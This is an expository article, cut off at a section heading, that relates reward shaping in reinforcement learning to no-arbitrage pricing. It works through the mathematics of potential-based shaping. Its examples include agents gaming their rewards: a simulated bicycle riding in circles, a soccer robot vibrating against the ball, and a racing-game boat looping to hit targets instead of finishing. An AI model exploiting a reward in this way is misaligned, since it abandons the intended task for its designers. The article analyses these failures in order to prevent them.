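# Reward cycles as arbitrage: what no-arbitrage theory says about reward shaping

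## What is a reward cycle, and how does reward shaping create one?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds extra rewards to those the task already gives, so that the learner gets some guidance before its first success. If the designer chooses these rewards carelessly, the learner may find a loop of behaviour that returns it to its starting point with a net gain in reward, and then repeat the loop instead of doing the task. Such a loop is a positive reward cycle. It resembles currency arbitrage, a round of exchanges that ends with more money than it began with. A theorem in financial economics links the absence of arbitrage to the existence of consistent prices.

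### The learning problem

Murphy (2024) sets out the standard vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. An agent, such as a robot or a program, interacts with an environment. At each step the environment is in some state (for a bicycle, its position, heading and lean). The agent chooses an action, such as turning the handlebars, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ.

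The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. The return from a given moment is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and an optimal policy is one whose expected return is as high as any policy can achieve. Discounting does two jobs in Murphy's account. It keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours getting things done early. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies seventeen steps away is worth 0.84. With γ = 1 there is no discounting and the return is a plain total. Many tasks stop at a terminal state, such as a goal, after which the agent earns nothing more.

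### Why designers add rewards

In many tasks, the natural reward arrives only at the end. An agent that starts with random behaviour may almost never get there, so it has no reward to learn from. Training can then require a great deal of experience. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) cites the example of OpenAI Five, a system that plays a team video game and needed 180 years' worth of play for each day of training.

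Animal trainers faced the problem first. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) that the psychologist B. F. Skinner had to reward a rat for any movement towards a lever to get it to push the lever. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), use the example of a dog that has to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Parr adds that a pet owner can keep adjusting the rewards as the animal improves, which may not be practical with a robot or an algorithm.

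In reinforcement learning, the designer usually writes the extra reward once, as a function F(s, s′) of the state s the agent leaves and the state s′ it enters. The agent then learns from R + F instead of the original reward R. The designer hopes that the best policy for R + F is also best for R, but the setup doesn't ensure this.

### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, with no matching penalty when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, which they write "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function"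 (quoted in Behboudian et al.).

The geometry explains why. On a circle far from the goal, the bicycle spends about half of each lap getting closer and the other half getting further away. The first half earned a reward and the second half cost nothing. If the payment were proportional to the ground gained, a circle of radius 20 metres would bring in payment for roughly 40 metres of progress on every lap, with no net progress at all. (Parr tells the story differently, with a bonus for balancing and an agent that circles because turning towards the goal is risky. The 1998 wording supports the version with a bonus for approach.)

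Harutyunyan and colleagues, who call this problem "positive reward cycles", reproduced it in a small grid. Their agent had to cross 20 by 20 squares from the top left corner to the bottom right, and it received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Moving right and then left therefore earned 1 and returned the agent to the same square. Across 50 runs, each with 100 attempts at the crossing (episodes), the agent with this naive bonus got worse over time as it learned to repeat a cycle instead of heading for the goal. Too little training can't explain this decline, because further training increased the R + F the agent collected while making it worse at the task.

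Most later work on shaping builds on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which traced several such "bugs" to the form of the extra reward. The other stock example is a soccer robot. In Parr's telling, the natural reward was for scoring, and the designers added one for getting the ball. The robot learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tried to score. This loop of contact, slight separation and contact again is tiny, but it has the same structure as the bicycle's circle.

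A boat-racing example is often cited alongside these two cases, although it differs from them in one respect. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game in which most people would assume the aim is to finish the race quickly. The game rewards players for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

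OpenAI had not added a bonus to this game, so F was zero. The score was the task reward, R, and the positive reward cycle was in R. A rule about which F a designer may safely add can therefore prevent the cycles in the bicycle and soccer robot examples, but it would not have prevented the boat's. DeepMind (2020) nevertheless calls the points for hitting targets a shaping reward, which makes sense only if finishing the race is the real task and the score is a hint towards it.

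Designers still write rewards of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a physical soccer robot that earns reward for getting closer to the ball and for moving the ball closer to the goal, with a penalty for every step and a bonus of 10 for a goal. The robot is also penalised when its distance to the ball grows, a penalty that the bicycle lacked. However, the progress terms switch off when the robot loses track of the ball, and the distance penalty is dropped when the robot dribbles the ball towards the goal. Each exception can leave a reward without its matching penalty, so the progress terms may not cancel around a loop, though the penalty per step and a separate penalty for losing sight of the ball reduce any surplus. The risk is easier to see when a language model writes the reward function. *When LLM Reward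 Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses which repeat at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish.

### A loop with three states

A small invented task shows the mechanism. It has three ordinary states, A, B and C, and a goal G, where the task ends. The agent starts at A and can move from A to B and from B to C. From C, it can go back to A or exit to G. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching G adds 10, and there is no discounting. The direct route A→B→C→G returns −3 + 10 = 7. Each lap of the loop before exiting lowers the return by 3, so an agent that makes k laps and then exits gets 7 − 3k. The best policy is to exit the first time the agent reaches C.

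Now a designer who wants to encourage progress towards C adds a bonus of 2 on A→B and another on B→C.

| Move | Task reward R | Bonus F | R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| B→C | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| C→A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C→G | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| One lap, A→B→C→A | −3 | 4 | 1 |

The last row holds the cycle sums. A cycle sum is the undiscounted total reward around a loop that returns to its starting state, and a positive reward cycle is a loop whose cycle sum is above zero. Under R + F, the direct route now returns 11 and each lap adds 1 instead of subtracting 3. So k laps followed by the exit return 11 + k, and another lap always increases the return. An agent that never leaves has collected 12 after twelve laps, more than the direct route returns, and its total grows without limit.

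This is why work on undiscounted problems usually excludes such cases. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a slide presentation of the paper by Ng and colleagues, Klassen (2016) lists the condition that, when γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach a terminal state with probability 1. The three-state loop violates this condition because a policy that always turns back at C never ends. Klassen's bicycle example violates it too. The bicycle moves along a short chain of positions, with a reward of −1 for each step, 100 for reaching the goal, and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back give a net reward of +1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

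The agent profits from looping only when the cycle sum of R + F is positive, so a positive cycle in F alone is a warning. In the table, both sums are positive. If the designer had offered a bonus of 1 on each move instead of 2, the cycle sum of F would still be positive, at 2, but that of R + F would be −1, because the penalty for moving would outweigh the bonus. The direct route would return 9 and a route with one lap 8, so the agent would go straight to the goal.

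A positive shaping reward on a single step also doesn't indicate a problem. Suppose the designer kept both bonuses of 2 and gave a shaping reward of −4 for the move from C back to A. F would then sum to zero around the cycle, and a lap would have a total reward of −3, as in the original task, even though two of the three steps would still have a bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that individual steps in a cycle can have positive shaping rewards even when the shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

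### The trader's version

Suppose a bank quotes three exchange rates. One dollar buys 0.90 euros, one euro buys 0.85 pounds, and one pound buys 1.40 dollars. A trader who starts with 1,000 dollars and makes all three exchanges gets 900 euros, then 765 pounds, then 1,071 dollars. The trader can borrow the initial 1,000 dollars, repay it a moment later and keep 71 dollars without putting up any money. If the quotes hold and there are no fees, the trader also takes no risk. If the bank offered only 1.30 dollars for a pound, the same exchanges would end at a loss, with 994.50 dollars.

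The first round of trades is an arbitrage, which is a set of trades that costs nothing, cannot lose money and can make money. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) compares the absence of arbitrage in finance with the absence of perpetual motion machines in physics. The trades closely resemble the three-state loop, with currencies as states and exchanges as moves. A round trip leaves the trader better off, and nothing stops the trader from repeating it. Exchange rates multiply while rewards add, but taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithms of the three rates sum to about 0.069, a positive total around a closed loop.

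The fundamental theorem of asset pricing, as *The fundamental theorem of asset pricing under proportional transaction costs* (2007) loosely states it, is that a market model is free of arbitrage if and only if all its assets can be priced consistently. For currencies, this means that each currency can be given a single price so that no quoted exchange rate is better than the ratio of the two currencies' prices.

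A reward designer would like something similar. If no loop yields a net reward, can each state be given a single number that accounts for the rewards between states, as prices account for exchange rates? And if so, is the shaping safe? Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because an agent that never goes in circles may still prefer the wrong route or stop in the wrong place. Ng and colleagues studied safety in the sense of policy invariance, meaning that adding the extra reward F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They proved it for extra rewards of the form F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ gives each state one number, much like a price.

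Research on reward shaping and research on asset pricing developed separately, the first taking its name and early ideas from animal psychology and the second growing out of economics. No published paper appears to apply the fundamental theorem of asset pricing to reward shaping. The closest work, *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), treats potential-based shaping as a gradient, in the sense of vector calculus, and connects it with the gauge transformations of physics, which change how a system is described without changing the observable facts. Any correspondence between safe shaping and arbitrage-free prices therefore has to be derived step by step from the definitions on each side.

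## When can every state be given a consistent price?

Suppose a task has finitely many states, each action leads to a known next state, and there is no discounting. A reward function then has consistent prices exactly when no loop has a positive total reward. If every loop sums to zero, the prices can usually reproduce every reward exactly. If some loops have negative totals, the prices set an upper limit on each reward, and some rewards fall below their limits. The exact case is much older and comes from banking.

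### Exchange rates that come from prices

Augustin Cournot (1838), in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, considered banking centres that all measure money in grams of silver. The exchange rate between two centres is the amount of silver a merchant pays in one for a gram payable in the other. If a draft on another centre costs more bought directly than through a third, everyone will buy through the third. If the indirect route costs more, the same argument applies to one of its two legs, because the rate in one direction is the reciprocal of the rate in the other. In equilibrium, the direct rate must therefore equal the product of the two rates on the indirect route.

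Cournot then pictured the centres as points on a straight line, with the distance between any two equal to the logarithm of the rate between them. The rates from one centre to all the others determine the rest, so with ten centres, nine rates are enough to work out all 90, counting both directions.

Gustav Kirchhoff published the equivalent law for electrical circuits in 1847, with voltages in place of the logarithms. Ellerman, in *Towards an Arbitrage Interpretation of Optimization Theory*, combines the two results as the Cournot-Kirchhoff theorem. It concerns a connected network of goods in which each arrow has a rate, the number of units of one good that a trader gets for one unit of another. Three conditions are equivalent:

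- Each good has a price, and every rate is the ratio of two prices.
- All routes from one good to another give the same overall rate.
- The rates multiply to one around every cycle.

Ellerman refers to earlier work for the proof, but the argument is short. *Defensive Rebalancing in Networks of Automated Market Makers* (Devorsetz and Herlihy, 2026) gives a version for markets where software quotes the rates.

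If the rate from good i to good j is P(i)/P(j), then the product of the rates around a cycle is one, because each price appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator.

Now suppose that the rates multiply to one around every cycle. Give one good, say the dollar, a price of 1. For any other good, choose a route from the dollar and multiply the rates along it to find how many units one dollar buys. The good's price is 1 divided by that number. Every route gives the same price, because a trader who goes out by one route and returns by another must end with exactly one dollar. These prices also reproduce every rate. Take an arrow from i to j with rate r. If a dollar buys x units of i, it buys xr units of j. The prices are then 1/x and 1/(xr), so the price of i divided by the price of j is r.

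The bank quotes 0.90 euros for a dollar and 0.85 pounds for a euro, so a euro is worth 1.111 dollars and a pound is worth 1.307 dollars. The prices are consistent only if the bank also gives 1.307 dollars for a pound. Its original quote of 1.40 dollars is too high, and the lower quote of 1.30 is too low. At 1.30, the original round of exchanges loses money, but a trader who could make it in the opposite order at the same rates would turn 1,000 dollars into about 1,005.53.

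The theorem requires a product of exactly one because Ellerman assumes that a trader can use every arrow in both directions, at the reciprocal rate when going backwards. A product below one is then as much an arbitrage as a product above one. Devorsetz and Herlihy's proof has the same step, but their trader sends only a small amount around the cycle, since each trade in their markets worsens the rate for the next. In their example, three pools of currency start with rates of 3 each, so a tiny trade around the cycle multiplies the money by 27. A trader who sends a whole dollar gets back only 27/14, or about 1.93 dollars.

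Cournot could treat consistent exchange rates as normal because banking transactions continually restore them. An agent that exploits a loop in a reward function does not correct it, since the bonuses in the three-state loop are the same on the hundredth lap as on the first. The designer therefore has to make the bonuses consistent in advance.

### From rates to rewards

Taking logarithms turns the theorem into one about sums. If the rate from i to j is P(i)/P(j), its logarithm is log P(i) − log P(j). Write F for the logarithm of the rate and Φ for minus the logarithm of the price. Then

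F(i, j) = Φ(j) − Φ(i),

and the products around cycles become sums. With states for goods and moves for exchanges, the result is that F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) on every move, for some potential Φ, exactly when F sums to zero around every cycle. This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1.

*Hodge-Compositional Edge Gaussian Processes* (2023) treats the logarithms of exchange rates as flows along the edges of a network. It describes an arbitrage-free set of rates as a gradient, the term *Calculus on MDPs* also uses for potential-based shaping.

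The potential Φ is unique up to an added constant. Ellerman (1990), in *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization*, shows that any two sets of non-zero prices for the same connected network are multiples of one another. In logarithms, multiplying every price by the same number adds a constant to Φ, which leaves the differences between states unchanged. A designer can therefore set Φ to 0 at any one state.

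In a currency market where every currency trades directly with every other, it is enough to check triangles. Most tasks don't connect every state directly to every other. The 20 by 20 grid in which Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's problem has no triangles. It has 400 squares and 1,520 moves, not counting attempts to walk into a wall. A potential with one value set to 0 has 399 values left to choose, and these determine all 1,520 rewards, so the rewards must satisfy 1,520 − 399 = 1,121 independent conditions. This matches the general formula in *Cycle Patterns and Mean Payoff Games* (2025) of m − n + 1 independent cycles for a connected graph with m edges and n nodes.

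On the grid, we can take 760 of the conditions to be that stepping to a neighbouring square and back earns nothing, and the other 361 to be that walking around a block of four squares earns nothing. The naive bonus for moves right and down breaks conditions of both kinds, since stepping to a neighbouring square and back earns a surplus, and walking around a block earns a surplus of 2.

### When moves go only one way

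Ellerman's cycles may run against the arrows, with the sign of F reversed on each backward step. Traders can usually exchange a currency back, but an agent often can't undo a move. In the three-state loop, for example, it can go from A to B but not from B to A. The agent can therefore follow only directed cycles, in which every step goes along an arrow.

If every state can reach every other, it is enough to check that the directed cycles sum to zero. Suppose they do, and take a cycle that uses the move a→b backwards, which contributes −F(a, b). Since b can reach a, there is a forward route from b to a. This route and the move a→b form a directed loop that sums to zero, so the route sums to −F(a, b) and can replace the backward step without changing the cycle's total. Replacing every backward step this way gives a closed walk that uses only forward moves. The walk may repeat states, but, as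 *Arbitrage-free exchange rate ensembles over a general trade network* (2014) points out, such a walk breaks up into cycles that don't. Each of these sums to zero, so the original cycle does too. Gleiss, Leydold and Stadler state the underlying fact in terms of linear algebra: when every state can reach every other, the directed cycles include a basis for the space of all cycles.

The condition about reaching every state matters because many tasks end. Suppose the three-state task had a second exit, straight from A to G, and the shaping rewards were 2 on A→B, 2 on B→C, −4 on C→A and 0 on both exits. The agent can't come back from G, so the only directed cycle is A→B→C→A, and its sum is zero. But the shaping rewards total 4 on the route to G through B and C and 0 on the direct exit, so an exact potential would need Φ(G) − Φ(A) to be both 4 and 0. The cycle that reveals this conflict follows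 one route to G and returns along the other against the arrows, which no agent can do.

This difficulty doesn't arise when C→G is the only exit, because that exit belongs to no cycle in either sense. Φ(G) can then be set to Φ(C) plus the shaping reward on the exit.

### An upper limit instead of an exact match

An agent that can't reverse its moves can't profit from a loop with a negative total. For such an agent, the natural condition is that no directed cycle has a positive sum, and the corresponding theorem has an inequality in place of the equation:

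No directed cycle has a positive sum of F exactly when some potential Φ satisfies F(s, s′) ≤ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) on every move.

For one half of the proof, we assume that Φ exists and add up the inequalities around any directed cycle. Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the right-hand side is zero and the cycle sum of F can't be positive.

The other half constructs Φ. Suppose that no directed cycle has a positive sum.

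1. Add an artificial state, the root, with a move of reward 0 to each ordinary state and no moves leading into it. Nothing returns to the root, so it creates no new cycles.
2. Define Φ(s) as the largest total of F on any walk from the root to s. At least one such walk exists, namely the direct move with reward 0.
3. Check that there is a largest total. If a walk visits a state twice, the part between the two visits is a closed loop with a total of zero or less, and cutting it out doesn't lower the walk's total. Only walks without repeated states need comparing, and there are finitely many of them.
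4. Take any move s→s′. The best walk to s, followed by this move, is a walk to s′ with total Φ(s) + F(s, s′). The best walk to s′ is at least as good, so Φ(s′) ≥ Φ(s) + F(s, s′). This is the required inequality.

Step 3 assumes that the number of states is finite. With infinitely many states, a diagram without loops could have infinitely many separate routes from one state to another, with total shaping rewards of 1 on the first, 2 on the second, and so on. These totals would have no maximum, so no potential difference between the two states would be large enough for every route.

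The theorem is the additive form of a result about markets. In *Non-conservative optimal transport*, Kováčová, Menz and Patel (2025) study investors who want to rebalance a portfolio but lose a little on each trade because the buying price is above the selling price. One unit of asset i buys P(i, j) units of asset j, and prices q are consistent if P(i, j) ≤ qᵢ/qⱼ for every available trade. They prove (Proposition 2.10) that consistent prices exist exactly when the rates around every directed cycle multiply to at most one. The proof treats −log P(i, j) as a distance, finds the shortest path from asset 1 to each other asset, and uses the lengths of these paths as the logarithms of the prices. The shortest path is the one with the largest total of log P(i, j), so apart from the change of sign this is the construction of Φ described above.

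The two proofs start in different places. Kováčová and colleagues measure from asset 1, so they need a directed path from it to every other asset, and their market has these paths. A task may have no state from which the agent can reach all the others. State A would work in the three-state task, but a maze with two separate entrances might have no such state. The other proof avoids this problem by starting from the root, which has a path to every state.

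The theorem applies to any rewards on the moves, whether these are F, R or R + F. For example, when the bonuses in the three-state task are 1 instead of 2, F has no potential even in the weaker sense, but R + F has one.

Exact and one-way prices also differ in how many cycles a designer has to check. Exact prices require every cycle to sum to zero, and checking a basis of cycles is enough because every other cycle is a combination of them. One-way prices require that no cycle has a positive sum, which a basis can't guarantee because the combination may involve subtraction. Suppose the agent could move both ways between A, B and C, earning 1 for each step in the direction A→B→C→A and −1 for each step in the other direction. The three cycles that go to a neighbour and back each earn 0, and the backward lap earns −3. These four cycles form a basis and none has a positive sum, but the forward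 lap earns 3. A test for positive sums therefore has to cover every cycle, which shortest-path algorithms can do without listing each one.

### Slack and the cost of trading

The slack on a move from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − F(s, s′), the amount by which the shaping reward F falls short of the potential difference. The one-way theorem requires the slack to be zero or more on every move. The potentials cancel around a loop, so the loop's total slack equals minus the cycle sum of F, whichever potential the designer uses. Every move in a loop therefore has zero slack if the cycle sum is zero, while a negative cycle sum leaves a fixed amount of slack to be divided among the moves.

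The three-state loop illustrates each case. The table lists the shaping rewards in the order A→B, B→C, C→A, with Φ(A) = 0.

| Shaping rewards | Cycle sum of F alone | Possible potentials |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 4 | None |
| 2, 2, −4 | 0 | Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(C) = 4 |
| 2, 2, −5 | −1 | Φ(B) from 2 to 3, Φ(C) from Φ(B) + 2 to 5 |

Φ(A) is 0, and the rewards are 2 for moving from A to B, 2 for B to C and 0 for C back to A. Φ(B) must therefore be at least 2 and Φ(C) at least 4. The move back to A then requires Φ(A) to be at least 4, which contradicts Φ(A) = 0. If the reward for that move is −4 instead, it requires only Φ(C) ≤ 4, and the only solution is Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(C) = 4.

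A charge of 5 relaxes that limit to Φ(C) ≤ 5 and creates one unit of slack. The root construction gives A, B and C potentials of 0, 2 and 4, which put all the slack on C→A. Potentials of 0, 3 and 5 put it on A→B, and 0, 2 and 5 put it on B→C. The designer can also split it by choosing potentials of 0, 2.5 and 4.75, which leave slack of 0.5 on A→B and 0.25 on each of the other two moves.

A market with trading costs allows the same freedom in choosing prices. Suppose a dealer buys a share for 99 dollars and sells it for 101. Kováčová and colleagues show that in such a market any price from the dealer's buying price to the selling price is consistent. An investor who values the share at 100 dollars loses about 1 per cent when buying and 1 per cent when selling. One who values it at 99 loses about 2 per cent when buying and nothing when selling. The choice of price changes how the loss is divided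 between the two trades, but buying and then selling always turns 101 dollars into 99.

The correspondence is exact in logarithms. If a trade preserves a fraction m of the value at the chosen prices, its slack is −log m. A round trip in the share preserves 99/101 of the value, so its total slack is 0.020 at any consistent price.

Cournot had already noticed that the exchange rate between two centres could differ from one by no more than the cost of shipping silver, since merchants would otherwise ship it. If shipping costs 2 per cent, the rate can lie anywhere between 1/1.02 and 1.02. *Discrete asset pricing under transaction costs and model uncertainty* (2026) likewise finds that transaction costs lead to an interval of admissible prices.

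We can also read the shaping rewards between two neighbouring states as a dealer's quotes. Suppose the agent gains 3 for stepping forward and loses 5 for stepping back. The gain is the dealer's buying price and the loss is the selling price, so the potential difference between the states can be anything from 3 to 5. In Klassen's bicycle example, the dealer would buy at 3 and sell at 0, losing 3 on each round trip.

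Rearranging the definition of slack gives

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − slack.

Any shaping reward without positive cycles is therefore a potential difference minus a penalty, which may be zero on some moves and large on others. In the three-state task with the extra exit from A to G, potentials of 0, 2, 4 and 4 for A, B, C and G match the shaping reward on every move except A→G, where the penalty is 4. Adding up the rewards around each loop would not detect this penalty, because no loop includes the exit.

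### Why a state's price is −Φ

Designers generally give high potentials to states near the goal, so it is tempting to read Φ as the price of a state. The sign has to be the other way round. Ellerman's additive version of the theorem makes this clear through the "boot", the cash that a person pays on top when swapping one item for a more valuable one. Someone who trades in a bicycle worth 100 dollars for one worth 150 pays a boot of 50, which is the price of the new item minus the price of the old. A shaping reward is cash that the agent receives for swapping one state for another, so it is minus the boot:

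F(s, s′) = price(s) − price(s′).

Comparing this with F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) gives price(s) = −Φ(s), up to a constant. The same minus sign appeared when the logarithms of exchange rates became rewards, and it appears again where Kováčová and colleagues use shortest paths instead of largest totals.

The reason is that the agent must later give back the bonuses it has collected. With shaping rewards of 2, 2 and −4, the agent has collected 4 by the time it reaches C, but it loses 4 when it returns to A. C is therefore worth 4 less than A, where both bonuses are still to come. The prices of A, B and C are 0, −2 and −4, so the shaping reward collected so far plus the price of the current state is 0 throughout the lap. If returning to A instead loses the agent 5, this sum falls by the slack on each move and is −1 after a full lap.

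*Calculus on MDPs* contains a discounted counterpart. When γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the discounted shaping rewards from a state s onwards add up to −Φ(s) on every infinite path, so −Φ(s) is the present value of the shaping reward that the agent has yet to collect.

The task's own reward can be priced in the same way, using the best return from each state. In the original three-state task, this return V is 7 from A, 8 from B, 9 from C and 0 from G, where the task ends. A move followed by the best return from the next state can't beat the best return from the current one, so R(s, s′) + V(s′) ≤ V(s), which makes −V a potential for R in the one-way sense. There is no slack on A→B, B→C or C→G. The move from C back to A has a slack of 3, which is the return the agent loses on each unnecessary lap.

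## What does potential-based shaping guarantee that the absence of positive cycles does not?

Any shaping reward without positive cycles is a potential difference minus slack. Undiscounted potential-based shaping is the special case with no slack, and it leaves the task's set of optimal policies unchanged. The absence of positive cycles in R + F is a much weaker guarantee. It prevents the agent from gaining reward by repeating a cycle, but the agent may still take the wrong route to the goal.

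### The policy invariance theorem

The proof uses Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, so an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in each state. For the task reward R, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Klassen sets out the argument of Ng and colleagues in a few lines of algebra:

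1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation.
2. On the right-hand side, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, the subtraction can go inside the maximum: Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
3. Write Q′ for Q − Φ and F(s, s′) for γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The equation becomes Q′(s, a) = E[R(s, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)].

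The last equation is the Bellman equation for an agent that learns from R + F. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one bounded solution, so the Q-values of the shaped task are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best actions remain the best. When rewards are not discounted, Klassen also requires Φ to be zero at the final state and every policy to reach that state eventually.

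The same identity holds for any fixed policy, optimal or not. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best possible return under R + F therefore falls exactly 0.1 short under R. This matters because learning usually stops at a good policy rather than a perfect one. The proof also covers random transitions, since it averages over next states, whereas the theorems about consistent prices assumed that each action leads to a known next state.

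### What the converse does and doesn't rule out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward R, no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R. Later papers often shorten this to the claim that the potential-based form is "necessary", but the converse does not imply that F causes harm in the designer's actual task.

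In the three-state loop, for example, bonuses of 1 on A→B and B→C have no exact potential but are harmless, because the task reward of −1 per move outweighs them over a full lap. If the task reward were −0.5 per move, the same bonuses would make a lap worth −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and the agent would circle forever.

The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so any action might lead from any state to any other. In a maze, for example, the agent might teleport between distant squares. Designers usually know more. *Calculus on MDPs* weakens the assumption by starting from a list of allowed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and a next state. The designer knows that all other transitions are impossible but may not know the probabilities of the allowed ones.

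The weaker assumption is that the list has "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, one action can lead to the first and a different action can lead to the second. The agent could then control where it goes under at least some of the probabilities the designer considers possible. Theorem 3 of Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave covers endless tasks with γ below 1 and bounded rewards. In these tasks, shaping with a bounded potential preserves the optimal policies for every task reward and every set of allowed probabilities. If the list has distinguishing actions, no other shaping reward does this.

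The proof of the second half begins with a task reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so if F preserves the optimal policies, every policy must also be optimal under F alone. Now take two endless paths from the same state. Because of the distinguishing actions, there are allowed probabilities under which the agent can follow either path with certainty. Both paths are optimal under F, so they have the same discounted total, and this total depends only on the starting state. Call it −Φ(s). The total from s equals the first shaping reward plus γ times the total from the next state, so

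−Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′),

which rearranges to F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A coin toss shows why the condition is needed. Suppose a task begins with a toss that the agent can't influence, and both outcomes lead to the same next state. A bonus of 5 for heads can't come from a potential function, because the heads and tails paths connect the same two states but have different total bonuses. The bonus still can't change any decision, because the agent makes none until the toss is over.

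Theorem 3's condition always holds in tasks where every action has one known result, because two different next states require two different actions. Even a designer who knows every transition must therefore use potential-based shaping to be safe for every possible task reward. Only some knowledge of the task reward R can justify another form of shaping.

### Two routes and no loop

A task with no loops is enough to show that the two guarantees differ. The agent starts at A and can reach the goal G through B or through D. There is no discounting, and the designer adds a shaping penalty of 2 to the move from A to B.

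| Move or route | Task reward R | Shaping reward F | R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| B→G | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A→D | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| D→G | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A→B→G | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| A→D→G | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The agent can't return to any state, so neither F nor R + F has a positive reward cycle. But adding F changes the best route from A→B→G to A→D→G, which earns 1 less in task reward.

The cause is the slack. If Φ is 0 at every state, the move A→B has a slack of 2 and the other moves have none. Other potentials can spread the slack differently but can't remove the imbalance. Adding up the definition of slack along any route from s to t gives

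total of R + F = total of R + Φ(t) − Φ(s) − total slack.

The potential terms are the same for every route from s to t, so only the difference in slack can change the agent's preference. The route through B has 2 more units of slack than the route through D, whichever potential the designer chooses, and this outweighs its advantage of 1 in task reward.

The same equation limits the damage. Let R\* and S\* be the total task reward and total slack of the best original route, and let R₁ and S₁ be those of the route the agent prefers after shaping. The agent's preference implies that R₁ − S₁ is at least R\* − S\*, so

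R\* − R₁ ≤ S\* − S₁ ≤ S\*.

The last step holds because slack is never negative. The agent can therefore lose no more task reward than the slack on the best original route, and it loses nothing if that route has no slack. In the two-route task, a penalty of less than 1 on A→B would leave the choice unchanged, and a penalty of exactly 1 would produce a tie. A penalty of any size on A→D would be harmless because it would affect only the worse route.

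If the task rewards for B→G and D→G were swapped, the route through D would be better even without shaping, and the penalty of 2 on A→B would be harmless too. Using slack therefore means guessing which moves the best policy avoids, whereas using a potential requires no such guess.

Shaping can also change the best policy when its rewards sum to exactly zero around every loop the agent can follow. Parr offers zero cycle sums as the intuition for the undiscounted case before moving to potentials, but they are not enough when the task can end in several ways. In the three-state task with a second exit, from A to G, the shaping rewards of 2, 2 and −4 sum to zero around the only loop. If the exit from A gives a reward of 8, the best original policy is to leave at once, since the route through B and C returns 7. With shaping, the longer route returns 11 and the early exit still returns 8, so the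 agent takes the wrong exit.

### Loops that are already in the task reward

Without discounting, potential-based shaping can't remove a positive reward cycle that the task reward already contains, whereas shaping with slack can. Potential differences cancel around any loop, so the cycle sum of R + F equals that of R for every choice of Φ.

A three-state task might have rewards of 1 on A→B, 1 on B→C, −1 on C→A and 9 on C→G before shaping. The total reward for a lap is then 1. Potentials can move reward between steps of the lap but can't change this total. A shaping penalty of 2 on C→A, which is pure slack, reduces the total to −1 and leaves the direct route at 11, so the best policy is now to exit on the first visit to C. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, and placing it on C→A keeps it off the intended route.

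The loop in OpenAI's boat race was of this kind. Adding a potential based on progress round the course would not have changed the value of circling in the lagoon relative to finishing the race. Discounting doesn't help, because the policy invariance theorem guarantees that any policy optimal for R stays optimal after shaping. Policy invariance is the wrong goal here, since the designer has to change the optimal policy to get the boat out of the lagoon.

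### The same effect from initial values

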